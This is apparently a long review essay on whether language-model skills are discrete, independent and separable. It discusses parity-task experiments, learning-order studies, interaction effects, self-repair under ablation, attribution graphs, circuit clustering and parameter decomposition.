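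When the training data included the atomic subtasks as well as the composite one, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples. When the data contained only the composite task, none of the 40 did, although they saw at least as many examples of it. This is probably because finding a parity becomes exponentially harder as the number of relevant bits grows, whereas a network that already computes the four small parities only has to combine four results.

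Networks with two hidden layers could do this by computing the small parities in the first layer and combining them in the second. As expected, networks with only one hidden layer learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. But they still did better than networks trained on the composite task alone, so combining results across layers cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers warn that the task is fairly contrived.

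This is clear evidence against independence as a general rule, because whether a network learned the composite skill at all depended on whether other skills were present in the training data. It does not test discreteness, because the researchers built the task out of separate parts. It also does not directly contradict separability, which concerns the finished model. A model might need to learn addition before algebra, but a researcher might still be able to score the two separately after training.

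A second set of experiments concerned where skills are located. The researchers trained networks on two families of parity tasks, then tried to remove one family and keep the other. They pruned each network, permanently deleting the neurons that seemed to matter least for the skill they wanted to keep, and then retrained it briefly. Often, even after deleting as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill, they could still partly recover the unwanted one. The two skills evidently shared neurons. How much they shared depended heavily on the random seed, which sets a network's starting parameters. In some networks the skills were separate enough for pruning to remove one cleanly.

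Sharing neurons was also avoidable. Further training on the wanted skill, with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero, made the networks sparser and permanently removed the other skill.

The researchers then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, an open language model, while trying to preserve its ability to predict Python code. After moderate retraining, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least relevant to Python. They found no sign of a distinct set of Python neurons, although a better way to score relevance might still reveal one.

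These results are evidence against the idea that each skill has its own components, which a researcher could ablate without affecting anything else. A skill could still be discrete but spread over many neurons, for example as a direction in the activations. The results also suggest that a map of where skills are located in one network may be wrong for another trained on the same data. One possible response is parameter decomposition, which looks for components in the weights rather than treating neurons as the units.

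### The order in which models learn

Skills can also affect one another during training even when they have nothing in common. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. If the network had learned them independently, the rare task should have taken about ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and rapid progress on it began just as the network finished learning the common one. They called this the Domino effect.

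Their explanation involves the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. One simple optimiser moves each parameter by a fixed amount, in a direction that depends only on the sign of its gradient. The more frequent skill has the larger gradient, so it determines almost all the signs until the network has learned it, after which the rarer skill determines them. Adam, a widely used optimiser, falls between this optimiser and ordinary gradient descent, in which the two skills do not interfere.

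Liu and colleagues summarise the competition in what they call the Resource model. Let *u*<sub>i</sub> be how much of skill *i* the network has yet to learn and *p*<sub>i</sub> its frequency. The skill then improves at a rate proportional to

*p*<sub>i</sub>*u*<sub>i</sub> / (*p*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *N*<sub>0</sub>),

where *N*<sub>0</sub> stands for effort that goes to no skill. As the network finishes the first skill, *u*<sub>1</sub> approaches zero and the share of the second one rises.

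A similar sequence can arise when one task depends on others. In another experiment, the third task was to find the parity of all the bits used in the first two. The network began to make progress on it as soon as it had learned both. When the researchers replaced it with a parity of the same size on unrelated bits, the network took much longer to learn it. Both versions are equally hard on their own, so only the connection to the earlier tasks can explain the difference.

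The two accounts also make different predictions for large models. The Domino model, in which skills are learned strictly one after another, predicts that loss declines at the same rate with training as with parameters. The quanta model predicts a slower decline with training. The original analysis of Chinchilla, a set of DeepMind language models, found an exponent of 0.34 for parameters. Given that figure, the Domino model would predict 0.34 for training and the quanta model about 0.25. The original estimate for training was 0.28, but a later reanalysis of the same data gave 0.37, which is closer to the Domino prediction. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling either.

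Their work is evidence against the independence of skills. It adds no support for discreteness, because it adopts the premise that skills are separate units and then lets a network learn each one partially.

The strongest evidence about learning order in actual language models comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* They designed 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. Another 38 tasks chained simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters at various points in training and recorded when each model first exceeded a fixed accuracy on each task.

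The models learned the tasks in a similar order. When a task counted as learned at a threshold of 80%, the average rank correlation over 45 pairs of models was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. The agreement fell substantially when the researchers set the threshold relative to each model's own best score, so it depends on how one defines learning a task.

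Liu and colleagues call this the implicit curriculum, and they expected composite tasks to emerge no earlier than their components. That was true in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its components, and in the other three it emerged before both. Those three all involved finding the first letter of a word.

These results make independence less plausible for language models, but they are weaker evidence than the parity experiments. A composite task is usually harder than its components, so a model might learn it later even if it learned it from scratch. The exceptions are also hard to explain if a model always has to master the components as the researchers defined them. A model might produce "RUNNING" without relying on a general ability to write in capitals.

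The study does not test discreteness, because the researchers were interested in the order in which models learned skills, not how suddenly they learned them. They could predict a composite task's learning curve quite well from the curves of tasks with similar internal representations. Using only simple tasks increased the prediction error in every model, by an average of 13.5 percentage points of accuracy. How a model learned the parts was therefore not enough to predict how it would learn the combination.

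### Quanta that build on one another

Some recent work assumes the quanta model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adds the condition that an architecture can express only some tasks, then shows that a more expressive architecture should learn more tasks with the same parameters and data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a scaling law in which the number of parameters and the amount of unique data jointly limit how many quanta a model can learn. Both papers show that the quanta model is useful for theory, but their derivations are not evidence that skills are discrete or independent, because quanta are among their premises.

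Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, revise the hypothesis so that quanta are still discrete but no longer independent, because one quantum can use the results of others. A network tends to learn next whichever available quantum has the highest ratio of demand to conditional complexity. Demand is the share of examples that require the quantum, and conditional complexity is how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. For example, the function *x*<sup>8</sup> is hard to learn directly but much easier for a network that can already square a number, because squaring three times gives the same result.

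They tested this on a new family of parity tasks. With 64 tasks, the loss on each one dropped suddenly, but the average loss fell more gradually, in a drop 22.6 times as broad as the typical drop on a single task. When a task combined two parities, its loss could fall in two steps, first to a plateau after the network learned one parity and then again after it learned the other. A polygenic prediction that depends on exactly two quanta should behave this way.

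The order of learning also depended on the training data. When composite tasks were only slightly more common than the tasks they built on, the network learned the simpler tasks first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the composite tasks first, apparently by a more direct route. Two networks could therefore have the same skill but different mechanisms for it, which is a reason not to assume that each skill has a single mechanism.

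Minniti and colleagues then trained a small transformer to turn numerals into words, such as "346" into "three hundred forty six". They extracted 13 candidate quanta from copies of the model saved at different stages of training and used them to build a substitute model with 35.7% of the original's parameters. When both models received the correct preceding words, they agreed on the most likely next token 84.7% of the time. Removing the connections that passed results between the candidates made the substitute much worse.

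The extraction method treats each candidate as either relevant or irrelevant to a given prediction, so it partly assumes that skills are discrete. But it allows each candidate to develop gradually over training, and the learning curves still looked like steps. This modestly supports discreteness for this one task, while the connections between the candidates are evidence against independence.

Naming a number has one right answer and follows a short, known procedure. Minniti and colleagues say that they have not tested their framework on natural language or large language models, and that complex skills may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines. Writing a couplet could well be such a skill.

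## The case that isolating sub-skills loses the interactions

Minniti and colleagues' substitute model needed both its parts and the connections between them. Critics of the sub-skill strategy expect writing to be similar. They think much of what makes a story or poem work comes from how a model's abilities affect one another. If they are right, a researcher could study each ability alone, get every result right and still not understand the writing.

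### Newell on results that do not add up

Newell (1973), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, criticised experimental psychology on these grounds while commenting on a set of symposium papers he considered excellent. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered, such as how quickly people recognise the number of objects in a small group. He also listed 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether the mind works serially or in parallel. He then imagined thirty more years of the same work, with another hundred phenomena and another forty questions, and could not see how it would produce an account of human behaviour.

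One of Newell's examples was an experiment in which people hear different items in each ear at the same time. They find it easier to report everything from one ear and then everything from the other than to report the items in pairs. This finding had led to hundreds of papers over eighteen years. A new explanation had just appeared in *Science*, and Newell was confident it would not settle the question either.

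He blamed this partly on the fact that people can do the same task by different methods. An average over several methods may describe none of them. In one of the symposium papers, people seemed to need 66 milliseconds for each additional object in a small group. When the researcher counted only the responses one person made without moving their eyes, the figure fell to 25 milliseconds.

Newell also thought psychologists were neglecting what programmers call control structure, the rules that determine when each basic operation, such as addition, runs. Psychologists were identifying the operations but leaving out the rules, so they could always invent another account of how someone had done a task. The four sub-skills of the couplet about Ana are also a list of operations, with no rule for what the model does if the right river's name doesn't rhyme.

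Newell proposed three remedies. Researchers could build complete processing models, which carry out the task they are supposed to explain. They could choose one complex task, such as chess, and design all their studies to fit into one account of it. Or they could build a single program that performs many experimental tasks. He spent much of his later career on the third, developing an architecture called SOAR until his death in 1992, according to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015).

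Newell still saw value in small experiments. He hoped that the number of known phenomena would double in ten years, and he praised Donald Dansereau's thesis, which relied on small experiments to model how people work out sums such as 17 × 638 in their heads. Dansereau measured the speed of each mental operation in a separate study and put those values into the model, instead of adjusting them until the model fitted. Newell offered this only as a partial example of his second remedy, and admitted that he knew of no complete success.

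The third remedy does little for researchers who study language models, because a language model is already a single program that follows instructions for many tasks, and its existence has not explained how it does them. The other two are more useful. Minniti and colleagues' substitute is a small complete processing model because it can turn numerals into words, and a comparable model of verse would have to write couplets.

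### Pure insertion

Isolating a component can also cause problems within a single experiment. In the nineteenth century, the Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders estimated how long a mental step takes by comparing two tasks, only one of which included that step. He timed people on both and subtracted one time from the other. Brain-imaging researchers later applied the same reasoning to brain activity. If people look at a picture in one condition and name it in another, the difference in activity should show what naming adds.

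This reasoning assumes pure insertion, meaning that a researcher can add a component to a task without changing the components already there. Karl Friston and colleagues objected in 1996 that the new component may well change the others. For example, people may look at a picture more carefully when they have to name it. The difference between the conditions would then include some extra visual recognition, which a researcher would mistake for part of naming. Price, Moore and Friston (1997) explained in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies* that the subtraction includes an interaction term, which is the effect of the added component on the existing ones.

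They proposed a factorial design, which varies two components independently. For example, people might view objects, name objects, view patches of colour and name the colours. If the difference between objects and colours is larger during naming than during viewing, naming has affected recognition and the insertion was not pure.

Ablation applies Donders's subtraction method to a model. A researcher who disables a rhyme circuit and compares the poems from before and after assumes that the rest of the model still works the same way.

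### Controlled and natural material

Some neuroscientists think researchers should give up much of the control. Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson (2020), in *Keep it real*, argue that naturalistic experiments, in which people might listen to a story or watch a film, should come first. Researchers originally used this material to check models developed in controlled experiments, and often found that the models explained little outside the conditions they were developed in. Nastase and colleagues argue that the brain evolved for a world in which many variables interact, so studying those variables separately may never lead to a satisfactory understanding of the brain.

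Critics of isolating sub-skills point to machine learning as an example of what researchers can achieve by giving up experimental control. Language models do owe their abilities to training on huge amounts of natural text. This shows that natural data can produce a capable system, but it doesn't explain how that system works.

The main objection to natural material is that it confounds causes. The tense scenes of a story may also have shorter sentences and more dialogue, so higher activity in those scenes could be a response to any of the three. *Ecological brain* (2024) is sympathetic to research in real settings but acknowledges that true causes are hard to disentangle there. *Beyond the Lab* (2026) says that controlled experiments offer precision and allow causal inference, but warns that isolating variables can obscure how cognition depends on its physical and social context.

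A compromise is to alter natural material in a controlled way, for example by scrambling the words of a story and comparing brain responses to the scrambled and original versions. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* (2024) notes that this makes a change in brain activity easier to interpret. But a scrambled story is unnatural, and the design limits which interactions the experimenter can observe.

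The dilemma is less severe for language models. A person can hear a story for the first time only once, but a researcher can run a model on the same story as often as necessary, changing one component each time and keeping everything else the same. This removes the practical obstacle to intervening on natural text, but the problem of pure insertion remains because the other components may behave differently after the change.

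### Measuring an interaction

The interaction term defined earlier for recall and rhyme has a general form. For any measure *m* of a model's output and any two components A and B that a researcher can disable, it is

*I* = *m*(both) − *m*(A only) − *m*(B only) + *m*(neither).

This is the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent.

Consider an invented case. A model has one component that supports rhyme and another that supports sense, and readers rate the quality of its lines from 0 to 1:

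| | Sense component present | Sense component removed |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyme component present | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Rhyme component removed | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Here *I* = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.3. Removing the rhyme component lowers the score by 0.5 when the sense component is present, but by only 0.2 when it is absent. This is plausible for verse, since a rhyme adds little to a line that makes no sense.

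Testing each component alone could not reveal this interaction. A researcher who removes one component at a time will get 0.9 with both present, 0.4 without rhyme and 0.5 without sense. The fourth cell could still hold any value, and if it were 0, *I* would be 0 and the effects would simply add up. Only a run with both components removed can distinguish that case from the one in the table. Someone who started with neither component and added each alone would see gains of 0.2 and 0.1 and predict a score of 0.6 for the two together, which is 0.3 too low.

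The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a model is choosing between two words, and two components each add 2 to a logit difference that starts at −4. On the logit scale, *I* is zero. On the probability scale, the word the components favour has a probability of about 0.50 with both components, 0.12 with either one and 0.02 with neither, so *I* is 0.28. Line quality has no natural scale, so critics who say that two parts of writing interact should show that the interaction appears on several reasonable measures.

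Components can also interact three or more at a time, so even complete data on every pair could miss an effect that appears only when three are present together.

### Why the parts of a transformer interact

A transformer's components can affect one another in many ways. Two skills may share neurons, as in some of the parity networks that Michaud and colleagues pruned. Features also share neurons, which researchers call superposition, so a neuron's response to one feature may depend on which others are active.

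At each position, an attention head's weights over the tokens it can read add up to 1, so if a head gives more weight to "key" in the couplet, less weight is left for "Paris". Normalisation links components more widely. Before the model computes its logits, a step such as LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so a large contribution from one component reduces the influence of all the others.

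Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, showed that such interactions affect ordinary activation patching. Here A is the component a researcher patches, and B is all the information that travels around it. The clean run has both, the corrupted run has neither, and the two kinds of patching supply the other terms of the formula. Corrupting A in the clean run measures its effect with B present, restoring A in the corrupted run measures its effect with B absent, and the difference between the two results is exactly *I*.

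Restoring a component and corrupting it can give very different estimates of its importance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, on sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John at the store, where the right answer is "Mary". Restoring one head in the corrupted run raised the logit difference between the two names by 2.575, while corrupting the same head in the clean run lowered it by only 0.294. The head ranked as the most important in the model by the first method and twelfth by the second.

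They also proved that the interaction has an upper bound that shrinks as the clean and corrupted activations get closer. In a grammar test where the two prompts differed by one word, the two methods ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On the Mary and John task, where the prompts differed more, the correlation was 0.509, and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

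This complicates the sub-skill strategy, because a good minimal pair changes as little as possible. Keeping the change small makes the experiment clean, but it may also make the components look independent. A small interaction on a minimal pair is therefore weak evidence that interactions are small in free writing, though it doesn't show that they are large there.

Some of the models that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods have a similar limitation. Tracr compiles explicit instructions into a transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found virtually no interactions in 99 of 129 models compiled this way. A method could score well on most of them without accounting for interactions.

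### Self-repair

Sometimes an ablation does surprisingly little damage because changes in other components make up for the loss. This is called self-repair, and it directly violates pure insertion.

An early example is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for sentences like the one about Mary and John, which Wang and colleagues described in 2023. Three attention heads are largely responsible for copying the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues report that removing all three changes the logit difference by only 0.28, from an initial 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest. Rhyme and sense interacted positively in the invented case, each making the other more valuable. The interaction here is negative, because a backup is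 most valuable when the component it backs up is missing.

Two studies from 2023 and 2024 showed that self-repair was not peculiar to that circuit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual-recall prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that self-repair might result from dropout, a training method that switches off random components. This model was trained without dropout, so that cannot be the general explanation.

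*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) then tested single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of Pythia's training data. It compared how much each head added directly to the logit of the correct next token with how much that logit fell when the head was ablated. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Self-repair appeared in many later layers of several models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better with the head ablated.

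LayerNorm accounted for perhaps 30% of the self-repair. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. This explains why even some heads in the last layer showed self-repair, although no later components could compensate for them. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

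Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They gave four open models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict on each. In every model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers then varied the signal in these core neurons instead of simply deleting it. A dose *λ* of 1 was the normal signal, 0 was a neutral midpoint, and −1 was the signal for the opposite verdict. In that range, the support that a later component *r* gave to the correct verdict was close to a straight line:

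*E*<sub>r</sub>(*λ*) = own<sub>r</sub> + γ<sub>r</sub>*λ*.

The slope γ<sub>r</sub> measures an interaction, since one component's contribution depends on the state of another. Of the 81 later components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so the component pushed against the core signal even in the intact model. When an ablation removes the signal, the opposition to it disappears too, which looks like repair. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

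If this explanation is right, self-repair is much more orderly than it seemed, though an ablation can still understate a component's importance. The evidence comes mainly from one kind of question with a one-word answer, and the researchers leave open whether the explanation extends to generated text. They also chose the 81 components partly for having weights that favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion with a negative slope may not be typical.

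Labels such as "backup" can also be misleading. Vaidyanathan and colleagues re-examined four of the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small, those Wang and colleagues thought behaved most like the main heads. Three of them had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were working. Another of the eight made the intact model's answers worse but improved them once the main heads were gone.

As a group, the heads outside the circuit showed the same kind of reversal. Ablating these 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit's 26 heads were intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. Whether the group was helpful or harmful therefore depended on what else was active.

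### Interactions need parts

Defenders of the sub-skill strategy can accept all these results, because each came from varying parts. *I* is undefined until someone has chosen an A and a B. Friston and his colleagues responded to the failure of pure insertion by varying two components at once, but they still had to specify the components.

Researchers also don't always have to test every combination. Gong and colleagues measured the effect of ablating each head in GPT-2 small before and after removing the three main heads, and ranked the heads by how much their effect had grown. The number of runs this takes is proportional to the number of heads. The ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model. They also proved that no score that examines components one at a time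 in the intact model can always tell a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The critics are therefore right that single tests are not enough, but a second round of tests can recover much of the information about interactions that the first round misses.

There is also evidence that interactions can be limited in extent. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating an attention layer substantially changed the contribution of one later attention layer but barely affected the others. This pattern is consistent with Simon's idea of near-decomposability.

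But this defence has limits, because a researcher who has divided a model badly could measure every interaction between the pieces and learn little about how it writes. Gong and colleagues had to know the main heads before they could look for the backups, and their central test used a circuit that other researchers had already mapped by hand. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that interactions are hard to interpret when a function is spread over many components, because each measurement then mixes several relationships.

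### What a study of the whole would need

Critics who want to study writing as a whole need to propose a method for doing so. The claim that everything interacts is compatible with almost any experimental result, so on its own it explains no more than a list of isolated skills does. Newell understood this, so he proposed specific research programmes as remedies.

Such a method would need a measure of the whole text, a way to change the model while it writes, and predictions that could be wrong. For couplets, researchers could choose one model and fix the measures of rhyme and sense in advance. They could then disable the components that support each, first separately and then together, in hundreds of poems. Adding the separate effects would give a definite prediction for the joint result. To support a holistic account, researchers would have to use it to make a different prediction before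 the experiment, and that prediction would have to be more accurate than the sum on poems not used to develop the account.

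## The case for finding the parts inside the model

To test whether rhyme and sense interact in a couplet, a researcher first has to decide which components support each. Some researchers think studies of sub-skills go wrong at this step. They agree that models have interacting parts, but they would find those parts in the model before naming them, much as Bechtel advised for the brain. Training doesn't define skills such as rhyme or recall, so the model's parts may not match them.

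Michaud and colleagues took this approach when they clustered gradients to look for quanta. Later methods look for parts in a model's activations, in how it handles different examples, or in its weights.

### Tracing one word back through the model

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate attribution graphs on an 18-layer model and the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". They first train a transcoder whose features can write to several layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to an estimate of the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If *a*<sub>k</sub> lists the activations of the features at layer *k*, and the matrix *D*<sub>k→ℓ</sub> holds what those features write to layer ℓ, the estimate for layer ℓ is

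*ŷ*<sub>ℓ</sub> = *D*<sub>1→ℓ</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *D*<sub>2→ℓ</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *D*<sub>ℓ→ℓ</sub>*a*<sub>ℓ</sub>.

Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the real MLP output, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Replacing the MLP outputs with these estimates gives a replacement model. The largest version, with ten million features, gave the same most likely next token as the original model for 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence.

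The substitute disagrees with the original half the time, which makes it a poor guide to any single answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reconstruct. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but it may compute it differently.

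Freezing these values also makes the connections easy to calculate. The input to each feature becomes a sum, in which each contributing feature adds its activation multiplied by a weight fixed for that prompt. The attribution graph is the network of all these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the output token.

The full graph is far too large to read, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute strengths of the direct connections, scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1, and put them in a matrix *A*. The entries of *A*<sup>2</sup> measure influence along paths of two steps, those of *A*<sup>3</sup> along paths of three, and the sum *A* + *A*<sup>2</sup> + *A*<sup>3</sup> + … measures influence along all paths. Removing the nodes with the least influence on the output typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces the behaviour it explains by about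 20%.

The researchers then group the remaining features by hand. Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation, but the researchers treat them as one unit because only the word's first letter matters here. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. The finished graph has three main routes, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates features for its initial in the right position, and these activate features that favour "DAG".

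The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test it by intervening in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of one group of features at a time and checked whether the groups further along the route changed as predicted. For example, reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "DA".

A graph can also show that what a researcher might have treated as a single skill has separate parts. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route runs from the word "sport" and favours the names of sports in general, while another runs from Jordan's name to basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either route greatly reduced the logit of "basketball" but had much less effect on the other route. Someone looking for a "factual recall" circuit might have noticed only the route from the name.

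### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The case studies they published are selected successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The case studies therefore show what the method can find, but not how often it would explain ordinary text.

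Freezing the attention patterns leaves one major gap. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it does not show why the model attended to that word. The reason is presumably that "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, on multiple-choice questions, the graph traces the answer "B" to the correct option but does not show how the model computed which option was correct. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention fixed in their interventions, so those experiments could not explain the attention patterns either.

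This is a serious limitation for the study of writing. In the couplet about Ana, a graph might show that information from "key" influenced a later word, but it could not explain why the model attended to "key" rather than "Paris". Keeping track of people and objects probably depends on many such choices.

The features may also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Larger transcoders produced more specific features. This makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism found in one prompt also operates in another, because the same mechanism may appear as different features in different prompts.

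By default, the graphs also show only active features, although a model's choice can depend on a feature that something else has suppressed. Explaining why a poem avoids an obvious word would often require looking at suppressed features. Unusual text can also be hard to interpret with these graphs. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the model's refusal of a request written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation.

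Longer text makes all this harder, because no single graph would cover an argument that develops over several sentences. A graph is also a less reliable guide to distant steps inside the model than to neighbouring ones. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

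Lindsey and colleagues think the method could catch some problems in a model's internal reasoning during a safety audit. But they say that finding nothing would be only modest evidence that the model is safe, because the method could easily miss what matters.

### Sorting examples before looking for a circuit

An attribution graph describes one prompt, whereas a circuit is supposed to describe a set of prompts. The standard procedure for finding a circuit gives every connection in the model an attribution score on each example and then averages the scores, so it can merge two mechanisms into one circuit. In the joint circuit for sums and boxes, 98% of the connections also appeared in at least one of the circuits found on a single task, so the joint circuit was not a third mechanism shared by the two tasks.

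Rai and colleagues proposed sorting the examples into groups before averaging, an approach they call data-driven circuit discovery. For each example, their program records the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total attribution. It compresses this record to twenty numbers and groups examples with similar numbers. The researchers then run an ordinary circuit-finding method on each group.

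They tested this on a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2 small. Some examples were sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the others were repeated sequences for the model to continue. The program had no task labels. It produced seven groups, four containing only sentences about people and three containing only sequences. Circuits from the sequence groups were highly faithful on sequences and scored close to zero on almost all the sentences about people, and circuits from the sentence groups showed the reverse. When the researchers split the same data at random, every group contained both tasks and its circuit worked on both. The program also separated the tasks in the two other mixtures they tried.

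The method was less reliable within a single task. The researchers had seven pairs of task variants in which the circuit for each variant failed on the other, which is good evidence that the mechanisms differ. The program placed between 87% and 100% of the examples in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% expected by chance. But only four of the seven pairs yielded circuits that clearly specialised in different variants. For pairs in which at least one variant's circuit also worked on the other, the results were not consistently better than a random split. The researchers also had to set the number of groups themselves, because the automatic criterion split these smaller datasets into too many.

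So far, the method can separate very different mechanisms but not subtle variants, and it still needs a correct and an incorrect answer for each example. It could, however, help test the transfer premise. A researcher could mix short factual prompts about rivers with lines of verse in which "Seine" competes with "Thames". If the method put the two kinds of text in different groups, and the circuit from each group failed on the other, recall in the factual prompts would be a poor model of recall in poems.

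### Decomposing the weights

Both methods so far describe what a model does on particular inputs. Parameter decomposition instead divides up the weights, including those of the attention layers, which Ameisen and colleagues' transcoder leaves out. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced an early version, and stochastic parameter decomposition later handled larger networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) developed an adversarial version and used it on a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

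Their method writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

*W* = *u*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + *u*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + … + Δ.

Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input, *v*, and writes one direction to its output, *u*. The remainder Δ is the difference between the matrix and the sum of its subcomponents, and training keeps this difference small. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms that share neurons.

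A second network estimates the causal importance *g* of every subcomponent at every token. If *g* is 1, the model needs the subcomponent there in full. If *g* is 0, it should be possible to weaken or remove the subcomponent without changing the output. More generally, the researchers may multiply a subcomponent by any number *m* between *g* and 1. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance estimates together, so that

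- the model needs as few subcomponents as possible at each token;
- its output stays almost the same for any permitted choice of the multipliers *m*;
- few subcomponents are important on a large share of tokens, which discourages the method from packing several mechanisms into one piece.

The second requirement is stricter than it may look, because subcomponents can cancel each other out. Suppose one adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removed everything unimportant at once could classify both as unimportant, even though removing just one would shift the logit by 3. There are too many combinations of multipliers to test them all, so the earlier stochastic method tried random ones. Bushnaq and colleagues also use an optimiser to search for the combinations that disrupt the output most. A subcomponent can count as unimportant only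 if the output holds up under this adversarial ablation. In effect, they look for hidden interactions while choosing the parts rather than in a later experiment.

The requirement should also prevent features from splitting into ever narrower ones. If the method replaced one general mechanism with many copies for different contexts, switching on the supposedly unimportant copies would distort the output. When the researchers increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

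The main decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were important at any one token. With all of them switched on, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the important ones, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original had reached after 8 to 12% of its training. The decomposition also failed against a more thorough adversary. After the adversary had searched for damaging combinations for 160 steps, the output bore little relation to the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness would be desirable, but it is unclear how much is enough.

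They used the subcomponents to study how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", to which it gives a probability of 0.586. The smallest set of subcomponents they found that could produce "her" had six members, which form two routes. One carries information that the princess is female to the next position, and the other detects a verb and favours a pronoun after it. When they also required the set to survive adversarial ablation, it grew to 150.

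| What happens to the other subcomponents | Probability of "her" with the set of 6 | Probability of "her" with the set of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Weakened at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Weakened adversarially | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small set is not a full explanation, even though it predicts "her" more confidently than the whole model does. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, it lacks the subcomponents that hold back other continuations. They believe the same problem affects much of the earlier research that isolates a small part of a network by masking the rest. If so, the usual faithfulness score is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is also measured with everything outside the circuit removed at once. The drawback of the stricter explanation is that it takes 150 pieces to account for one pronoun in a very small model, and the researchers did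 not try to interpret them all.

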